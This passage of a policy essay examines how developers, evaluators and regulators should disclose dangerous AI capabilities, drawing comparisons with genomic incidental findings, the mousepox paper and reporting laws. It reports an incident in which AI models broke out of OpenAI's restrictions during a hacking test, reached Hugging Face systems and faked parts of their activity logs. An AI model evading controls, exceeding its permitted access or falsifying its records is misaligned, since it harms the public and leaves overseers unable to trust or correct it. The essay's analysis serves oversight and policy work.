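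### The mousepox experiment

In all these cases, the argument is about privacy and peace of mind. Nobody worried that a warning would give more people Huntington's disease, but biologists who study dangerous viruses do have to worry that a warning could lead to more disease.

Around the turn of the century, the Australian scientists Ronald Jackson and Ian Ramshaw were looking for a way to control plagues of mice. With their colleagues, they altered mousepox, a virus that doesn't infect people, in the hope of making mice infertile. Instead, the altered virus killed the mice, including those with a natural resistance to the disease and many that were vaccinated. Mousepox is a relative of smallpox, so the obvious fear was that somebody might alter smallpox in the same way.

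This was clearly an incidental finding, since the team was trying to make the mice infertile and killed them instead. After the *Journal of Virology* published the experiment in February 2001, two other virologists, Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs, wrote to the journal that earlier research had made the result predictable. Meserole told Congress much the same about Claude Mythos Preview 25 years later.

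Supporters of publication argued that governments and scientists needed to know such a virus was possible so that they could prepare. They also thought secrecy would achieve little, because the relevant ideas were already in the literature. Critics replied that the paper contained the method as well as the warning. Their objection still has some force even if experts could have guessed the result, because less skilled people learned from the paper that the approach works, which can save years of failed attempts.

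In 2003 an American team announced that it had made an even deadlier mousepox virus to test defenses against it. This supports both sides, because publication had helped people work on protection but had also led to a deadlier virus.

### American rules for dangerous results

The mousepox paper was one of the cases that led the United States to write rules for "dual use research of concern", meaning legitimate biology whose results others could directly misuse to cause serious harm. Rules issued in 2014 for institutions with federal funding covered 15 dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins, and seven worrying effects, such as making a vaccine useless. They applied to experiments that aimed at one of these effects and to those that produced one unexpectedly.

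If an experiment produced such an effect, the scientist had to inform a review committee at her institution. The institution had 30 days after the review to notify the agency funding the work. If the committee found that the research was of concern, the institution had 90 days to draft a plan for reducing the risk. The plan could require better security, a change in the experiment, or care over how and when to publish.

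Mousepox was not among the 15, so even an American team with the same result could have fallen outside the rules. The rules also applied only to laboratories with federal funding, so a purely private laboratory could ignore them. Most AI developers would be free to do the same under a similar scheme.

A broader policy, issued in May 2024, covered more organisms and added stricter review for work that might create a pandemic virus. Scientists were expected to reassess their research throughout a project, not only when they applied for funding. The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order that paused federal funding for the riskiest experiments and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The deadline passed that September without a new version. Researchers therefore entered 2026 under a policy the government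 had already decided to rewrite. Any replacement issued since then may have changed the details.

### When a warning spreads the danger

The trial judge in Donna Safer's case thought it mattered that a genetic risk is already inside the relative, while an infection comes from outside. The appeal court was right that this doesn't affect whether a doctor should warn Donna, but it greatly affects how openly anyone can warn. A doctor could have explained Donna's variant on national television without causing polyposis in any viewer, although this would have violated her father's privacy. But if a developer explained on television how to make a model design a virus, some viewers might try it.

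The joint account also fails here. A family can share a result among all its members because none of them can use the variant against the others, but the public includes people who would use a dangerous AI ability to attack everybody else. The joint account seems to suit AI at first because everyone has a stake in such an ability and nobody can claim it as a private matter.

A developer can limit the problem by separating a finding into parts, since most people who need a warning don't need all of it:

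| Part of the finding | Who needs it | What an attacker gains from it |
|---|---|---|
| The ability exists | Governments, other developers, the public | A reason to look for it |
| What is exposed, such as a type of software | Those who can protect it | A target |
| How the evaluators brought the ability out | The developer and a few trusted testers | A method |
| What the model produced, such as working attack code | Those who must build the fix | A weapon |

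The timing of a disclosure matters as much as its content. Suppose defenders need six months to prepare, and each month an attacker has a 5% chance of discovering the ability independently. If the developer publishes everything at once, attackers have six months before the defenders are ready. If it tells only the defenders, the chance that an attacker discovers the ability before they are ready is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. If it tells nobody, the chance of discovery rises to 71% within two years, and the defenders are still unprepared.

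Telling defenders is also risky, because any of them might leak. Suppose each organization has a 1% chance of leaking during those six months. Telling ten of them then creates about a 10% chance of a leak, and telling fifty creates about a 39% chance. A developer should still tell the defenders early, but the risk of a leak is a reason to be selective about who gets the method.

### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

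Software researchers have long handled this with coordinated disclosure, which Anthropic used for the bugs that Mythos Preview found. In June 2024, AI policy researchers who had interviewed 66 experts proposed a version for dangerous AI abilities, with three roles: finder, coordinator and defender.

1. A finder discovers the ability. This could be the developer, an evaluator it hired, a government tester or an independent researcher.
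2. The finder sends the evidence to a coordinator, preferably an office inside the US government. A finder from outside the company also tells the developer.
3. The coordinator sorts the reports by seriousness and passes the important ones to the agency responsible for that kind of threat.
4. The agency checks the evidence and brings in other defenders, such as security companies for a hacking ability, or companies that make DNA to order for a biological one.
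5. The defenders act before the public hears the details. They might repair software, screen customers' orders more carefully or protect the model against theft. The developer might restrict the model or stop training it.

In the researchers' hypothetical example, a developer finds partway through training that its model has become much better at attacking critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, which alerts CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. CISA verifies the result, and the developer and the government then use the model's ability to find and fix weak points.

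The scheme gives defenders extra time only if attackers don't know about the ability or can't get a model that has it. It therefore works best before release. If the developer has already published the model's weights and somebody posts about the ability online, neither condition holds, and defenders might as well hear about it publicly.

Many of the experts complained that definitions of a dangerous ability were too vague. Companies afraid of blame might therefore report everything and overwhelm the coordinator, while others might report nothing because they weren't sure the law would protect them. Geneticists solved the same problem with classes of variant and a list of genes, but AI developers have nothing as precise.

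AI companies have since put parts of the idea into practice, though not quite as its designers wanted. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". This gets warnings to rival developers quickly, but the companies that find the dangers also run the channel. The same month, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a separate center to coordinate reports of flaws in AI systems, along with legal protection for independent testers. They argued that a flaw in one company's model often affects other companies' models too, so reporting it to one developer isn't enough.

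In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI followed much of the sequence when they told the US government about the cryptographic weaknesses before telling the public. The confusion that followed suggests that nobody was clearly responsible for deciding what each group should hear and making sure the messages agreed.

It is harder to decide when secrecy should end. Secrecy about a software flaw ends when the flaw is fixed or a deadline passes, but no fix removes an ability, so a developer could always claim that the world isn't ready. The best answer is probably to set separate dates for each part of the disclosure. The developer could announce within weeks that the ability exists, name what is exposed once its owners have had time to protect it, and release the method only if an outside reviewer agrees that this would help defenders more than attackers. The methods behind some biological results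 might therefore never be released.

### Who loses from secrecy

Any private warning favors the people who receive it. The companies with early access to Mythos Preview could start fixing their software, while small hospitals and volunteer software maintainers had to wait. This is partly justified, because fixing Microsoft's software also protects the hospitals that use it. But anyone who had known about the cryptographic weaknesses a week before the news spread could have profited by selling Bitcoin before its price fell. Coordinators should keep a record of who received each warning and when, and forbid recipients to trade on it. They should also warn organizations that can represent small users.

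Secrecy also delays outside checking. Every Icelander who went to the hospital with a positive result from the website could have a second test, and all the second tests agreed with the first. Outsiders can't check an AI ability when the evidence is secret, so a developer can easily exaggerate a result for publicity or play it down to protect a launch. Anthropic's hashes will eventually prove what it knew in April, but nobody can use them to judge the danger today. A better remedy is to give the full evidence immediately to a few testers who have no stake in the product, and let them publish their opinion of how serious the danger is without revealing the method.

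The objection about other countries is the hardest to meet. An AI model developed in California can be used against a power grid anywhere, but a coordinator inside the US government answers to Americans. Governments also have mixed motives, since a flaw that endangers a country's own networks may be useful for spying on another's. The 2024 proposal suggested sharing reports with close intelligence allies, particular countries, or wider bodies such as the Australia Group, whose members coordinate controls on exports that could help make chemical and biological weapons. It also suggested that the US give other countries credible evidence that it won't turn the ability into a weapon, but most of the world would still depend on an American decision about whom to trust.

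A dispute over bird flu shows how difficult selective sharing can be. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked two scientific journals to leave the methods out of two studies in which researchers had made the virus spread more easily between mammals. Countries with outbreaks had good reason to want the details, but nobody had a working system for sharing them only with the right people. In March 2012, after seeing revised versions, the board backed publication, by 12 votes to 6 in the more disputed case, and both papers appeared in full.

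A developer can give every country, at the same time, the parts of a warning that don't help attackers much. Advice to move to newer cryptography, for example, doesn't reveal how to break the old kind, and hospitals in Jakarta and Boston can both follow it. Telling every government the full warning in confidence wouldn't solve the problem, because one of them could leak it. If each of 190 governments independently had a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be about 85%.

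## Who must report, to whom, and who may speak

In genome sequencing, a laboratory finds a dangerous variant and a doctor tells the patient. A patient who is never told may be able to sue. An AI developer is usually responsible for both finding an unexpected capability and disclosing it, and most of the new laws require it to report an incident only after serious harm.

### The chain from laboratory to patient

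*From Genetics to Genomics*, a legal review from 2020, describes the duties of laboratories and clinicians. A laboratory probably has to tell the clinician about a harmful variant it comes across within the analysis the clinician ordered, if reporting it would help prevent harm. The clinician must then offer the result to the patient, and either act on it or refer the patient to a specialist. The clinician doesn't have to check the laboratory's interpretation against other databases unless there is reason to doubt it.

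This is only probable because courts have decided few cases. *Genomic medicine and the “loss of chance” medical malpractice doctrine* counts about 200 reported malpractice cases in genomic medicine over four decades, covering every kind of mistake from missed diagnoses to results that never reached the patient. When Clayton and colleagues reviewed lawsuits over incidental findings in 2013, they found none in genetics and had to rely on cases about medical scans. The ACMG calls its recommendations "completely voluntary", as Schaare and colleagues point out, but a court can treat professional guidance as evidence of good practice.

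In one of the first lawsuits of this kind, *Williams v. Quest*, a mother sued a laboratory over the death of her son, who had seizures. The laboratory had found a variant in an epilepsy gene and classed it as uncertain. The boy received a drug that doctors now know is wrong for people with that variant, and he died in 2008. The laboratory reclassified the variant as pathogenic in 2015. His mother argued that it should have known this from the start or corrected its report sooner. The case was still pending in 2020.

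*Needles, Haystacks, and Next-Generation Genetic Sequencing* (Brown, 2018) argues that patients should not be able to sue a laboratory for failing to tell them directly about a secondary finding. American law generally doesn't require anyone to rescue a stranger. The main exceptions are for people who created the danger and people with a special relationship to the victim, such as a doctor. A laboratory did not cause the patient's variant, and it deals with the doctor rather than the patient. Brown accepts that a laboratory may still have an ethical obligation to report.

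The law requires even less of researchers. *Can I be sued for that?* found no explicit legal duty in the United States to disclose significant research findings, although one was emerging internationally. According to *The Legal Implications of Report Back in Household Exposure Studies*, Maryland was the only state whose courts had given researchers specific duties of care. In a case about methods of removing lead paint, the state's Court of Appeals held that researchers must protect participants from unreasonable harm and promptly tell them about hazards of the study.

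An AI developer is more like the lead paint researchers than a laboratory, because its own work creates the danger. Brown's main reason for sparing laboratories therefore doesn't apply to it. But a court might reject a claim by, say, a hospital that hackers attacked with the developer's model. Brown notes that a duty of care is normally owed to a particular group of people, not to the whole world, and a model's possible victims include almost everyone. Lawsuits also come too late to work as warnings, so the reporting laws matter more in AI than in medicine.

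### What counts as an incident in California

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, and it places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The legislature explains in its opening findings that timely reports help the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. That reasoning seems to support requiring a report when a developer finds such a capability.

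It usually doesn't. Developers have to report a "critical safety incident", and the law recognizes four kinds:

- Somebody steals, alters or gets into a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The law reserves "catastrophic" for risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
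- The developer loses control of a model, and somebody dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behavior.

A developer's discovery that its model can design a deadly virus therefore does not count as an incident. The last kind of incident requires no harm, but it concerns what a model does to its developer, not what the model can do.

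Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, tested the definition on the break-in at Hugging Face. Nobody died or was injured, so the incident could qualify only as deception. The models had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but in July outsiders could not tell whether they had tried to hide it. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception probably did not apply, because this test was meant to measure hacking skill. The hardest requirement to meet was a materially higher catastrophic risk, since the break-in caused limited financial damage and any disaster it might foreshadow was a long way off. Arnold and Llerena concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it.

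An official from California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, agreed at a hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. METR and Redwood Research published their analysis 16 days later, which showed that the models had faked parts of their activity logs. That makes the case for deception much stronger, but it doesn't settle the question of catastrophic risk.

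The order of events supports Arnold and Llerena's main complaint, that a developer or official needs the facts to decide whether the law requires anyone to supply them. They would have developers report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, including unexpected information and signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking. This would cover most findings that matter, but "unexpected" is a poor legal trigger because a developer could argue that it had expected the result, much as Meserole argued that nobody should have been surprised by Mythos Preview. A rule would be harder to dispute if it required a report whenever a model crossed one of the developer's published danger thresholds, or when the developer could not rule this out.

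Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes the attack would have been covered by his earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. OpenAI opposed that bill, but after the attack it asked California to strengthen SB 53, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported.

SB 53 provides two other ways for test results to leave the company. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. Less than two months passed between the first sighting of OpenAI's models on the internet and the company's public admission, so both could have happened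 between two quarterly summaries.

### New York, Europe and Washington

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 defined incidents to include a model acting on its own, without a user's request, if this gave clear evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. That wording might well have covered the attack on Hugging Face. The amended law, which takes effect in January 2027, uses California's narrower definition, as does SB 315 in Illinois. New York has a stricter deadline, however. Developers must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has happened, according to Governor Kathy Hochul's announcement of the law.

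The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, which supervises them. A serious incident again means actual harm, such as a death, major damage to property or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. The Code of Practice that accompanies the Act sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm, with 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

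The Code handles test results separately. Developers that have signed it must send the AI Office a report on each of these models, including evaluation results, by the time they put the model on the market. They must update the report if they have reason to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds. If a developer discovers six months after release that its model can plan a biological attack, it would therefore normally have to tell the AI Office, even if nobody has used the ability. For released models, this is closer to a duty to report unexpected abilities than anything in the American state laws.

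The United States briefly had a federal rule of this kind. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies training very large models to give the government their safety test results, whether or not anything had gone wrong. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Testing agreements with the government are voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first ones in August 2024, giving the AI Safety Institute (now called CAISI) access to major new models before and after release. Such access lets officials discover an ability themselves, but only in the models a company shows them. In November 2026, California's governor still described Washington's approach as voluntary in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

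*The strongest AI bills yet*, an article by the news site Transformer, describes three major proposals before Congress in early December: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they might see a surprising result at the same time as the developer.

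| Rule | Does a dangerous test result alone trigger a report? | Who receives it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, incident reports | No, except for some kinds of deception | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| California, internal-use summaries | Yes, if it appears in an assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | About every three months |
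| California, release reports | Yes, in summary | The public | By the release date |
| New York (from January 2027) | No, except for the same kinds of deception | The state | 72 hours |
| EU, incident reports | No | AI Office | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| EU Code, model reports | Yes, for models on the market | AI Office | By the release date, then updates |
| US testing agreements (voluntary) | The government may find it by testing the model | CAISI | No general deadline |
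| Bills in Congress (proposals) | Government evaluations could reveal it | A new federal regulator | Before release, under the MONITOR Act |

The short reporting deadlines apply to harm, while test results mostly don't have to be reported until a release or a scheduled report. No law in the table requires a developer to report a newly discovered dangerous ability to anyone within days. The medical equivalent would be requiring a laboratory to report a *BRCA1* variant quickly only once the patient had cancer.

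### Models that never leave the company

Developers often use their strongest models internally for months before release, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the public versions. Some models are never released, including the one behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion. The Next Web reported that Europe's duty to report incidents may not cover that model, because the duty begins when a developer places a model on the market.

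The Act's text strongly supports that reading, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. However, the preamble excludes purely internal use only if that use isn't essential to a product for other people and doesn't affect anyone's rights. A model that writes the code for a company's public products might therefore count as being on the market, but it is hard to say the same of a research model taking a hacking test. OpenAI's position would be weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, if it was already on sale in Europe at the time.

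California's internal-use summaries do apply to unreleased models. But *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) found that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies what developers should disclose about such models, and it proposes a list. Developers would explain how an internal model's abilities differ from those of public models, including any sudden jump in an area such as hacking. They would also report how long the model works without human direction and how many of its changes to the training process a human expert checks. They would report test scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first.

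The main objection is that these details help competitors. If a company reveals that it has moved much of its computing power to internal use, rivals may hurry to do the same. Charnock and colleagues would give the public a summary and give regulators or trusted outsiders the rest. This works for most of their list. It matters most for a sudden jump in hacking ability, because a regulator who learns of the jump can begin warning defenders before the public knows.

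But the regulator must be able to pass the warning on. SB 53 expressly allows California to forward incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the federal government. It doesn't expressly allow this for the internal-use summaries, and only staff with a specific need to know may see them. Arnold and Llerena find such limits confusing, since these summaries are among the most likely sources of information about threats to national security. The limits protect trade secrets, but a state emergency office can do little by itself about a model that can attack networks across the country.

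OpenAI has shown that a company can announce such a finding early. In August 2026 it said that its unreleased model Astra had reached a critical safety threshold and might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security. The announcement came within weeks of the Hugging Face scandal, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do without public scrutiny.

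### What the developers promise

The safety frameworks of the three leading American developers differ in whom they promise to tell. In the September 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind said it aims to inform the appropriate government authorities if a model reaches a danger threshold and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. It might also inform other outside organizations. Because the risk must be "unmitigated", a developer that believes its safeguards work would have nothing to report.

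In its October 2024 framework, Anthropic promised to notify a US government body whenever a model needed more than the company's basic level of protection, however good the added safeguards were. Its frameworks since February 2026 have put more weight on informing the public, through risk reports every three to six months. OpenAI's April 2025 framework focused on publishing test results and the reasons for its decision at each major release, though the company could redact them. OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack.

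These documents provide for little disclosure to rival companies, which mostly rely on a separate Frontier Model Forum agreement to share information about "capabilities of concern".

SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so a clear promise to notify the government is now legally binding in California. A watchdog group, the Midas Project, has already tried to use this requirement. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the group accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required, which OpenAI denied. The requirement makes existing promises more useful, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less, or to write "aim to" where they used to write "will". Legislators could remove that incentive by setting a minimum duty to notify. In November 2026, Newsom's office made a similar, nonbinding recommendation that the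 state set basic standards for all AI companies and require more incident reports.

### Outside evaluators and what they may publish

If a developer doesn't disclose an unexpected capability, an outside evaluator may be the only other party that knows about it. Whether the evaluator can disclose it depends on its agreement with the developer.

On November 5, 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on access to the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that publishing the evidence could help other developers speed up too.

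This reason is plausible, because a method for speeding up AI research is useful to anyone who reads it. The redactions also didn't stop METR from criticizing Anthropic, since it said separately that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. The arrangement's weakness is that the company under examination chose what to remove.

SB 53 offers a partial remedy, but only for documents that a developer itself must publish. A developer that redacts one must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and must keep the full version for five years. Applying the same rule to outside evaluations would take little effort and would let a court or regulator check later whether the secrecy was justified.

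A developer can also avoid the need for redactions by restricting what evaluators examine. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood agreed to cover only June 26 to July 13 in the Hugging Face investigation, though other accounts say the period was one week. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how serious its security failures were, or how well it had investigated and repaired them. Their report therefore described the models in detail but contained almost nothing about the company. State governments have used their legal powers to seek the missing information. California's attorney general opened an investigation, Alabama's sent a subpoena, and 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its documents.

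### Employees who speak

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR took place, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

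Outsiders don't know exactly what the researchers shared, so they can't judge which account is right. A company may have good reason to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, even if the person meant well. But evaluators depend on employees who can talk to them frankly, and the dismissals may make other employees more cautious, whatever the true reason was.

California's whistleblower rules would not clearly protect an employee who talked to an outside evaluator such as METR. SB 53 forbids developers to punish a "covered employee" for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. The report must go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The list does not include outside evaluators or journalists.

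The law also protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor would not qualify, and an engineer on another team who stumbles on a dangerous ability may not either. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces the narrow coverage to late amendments. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law when they report a violation, but a company doesn't violate SB 53 by keeping quiet about an ability that the law doesn't require anyone to report.

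The protection is fairly strong for the employees it covers. They can report a danger before it causes harm, so a safety researcher may tell the attorney general about a dangerous ability that the company has no duty to report as an incident. If the company dismisses the researcher and the case goes to court, the researcher need only show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed the researcher anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

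The simplest improvement would be to protect anyone who works on a model, including contractors and outside evaluators, and to add the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to the list of recipients. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page already invites the public to report critical safety incidents confidentially, but SB 53's employee protections do not name that office.

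### A doctor's duty and an evaluator's contract

A doctor employed by a hospital still owes the patient a duty that the hospital can't cancel. If a manager told her to hide a harmful variant because the news would embarrass the hospital, she could lose her license for obeying, and the patient could sue her. These risks give her a strong reason to refuse and a good excuse for doing so.

An evaluator has no such duty to the people a model might harm. In genomics, it most resembles the researchers in *A genetic researcher's devil's dilemma*, whose confidentiality agreements with participants in principle leave no room for warning relatives. Researchers have good reason to honor these agreements, because participants trusted them with very private information. An evaluator's contract can protect legitimate secrets, but it is a much weaker reason for leaving other people unwarned, because it protects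 a company that built the possible danger and profits from it.

Making evaluation a profession, with licenses and conflict-of-interest rules, could give evaluators a doctor's independence. California has begun to do this with two recent laws. One creates a framework for independent organizations that verify the safety of AI systems, and the other sets up a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also recommended safe harbors, which would legally protect outsiders who test models in good faith.

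Until such a profession exists, a contract could include one fixed exception. If the evaluator finds that a model has crossed an agreed danger threshold, or has reached a system outside the company, it may tell a named government office without the developer's permission. The exception would not cover publication, so it would expose few trade secrets. Developers might then choose evaluators who don't insist on the exception, or refuse outside tests altogether. This is a serious objection while testing is voluntary, because an evaluator without access learns nothing. The objection would be much weaker if the law required outside testing and made the exception part of every contract. California could do this if it adopts the independent oversight that Newsom's office recommended.
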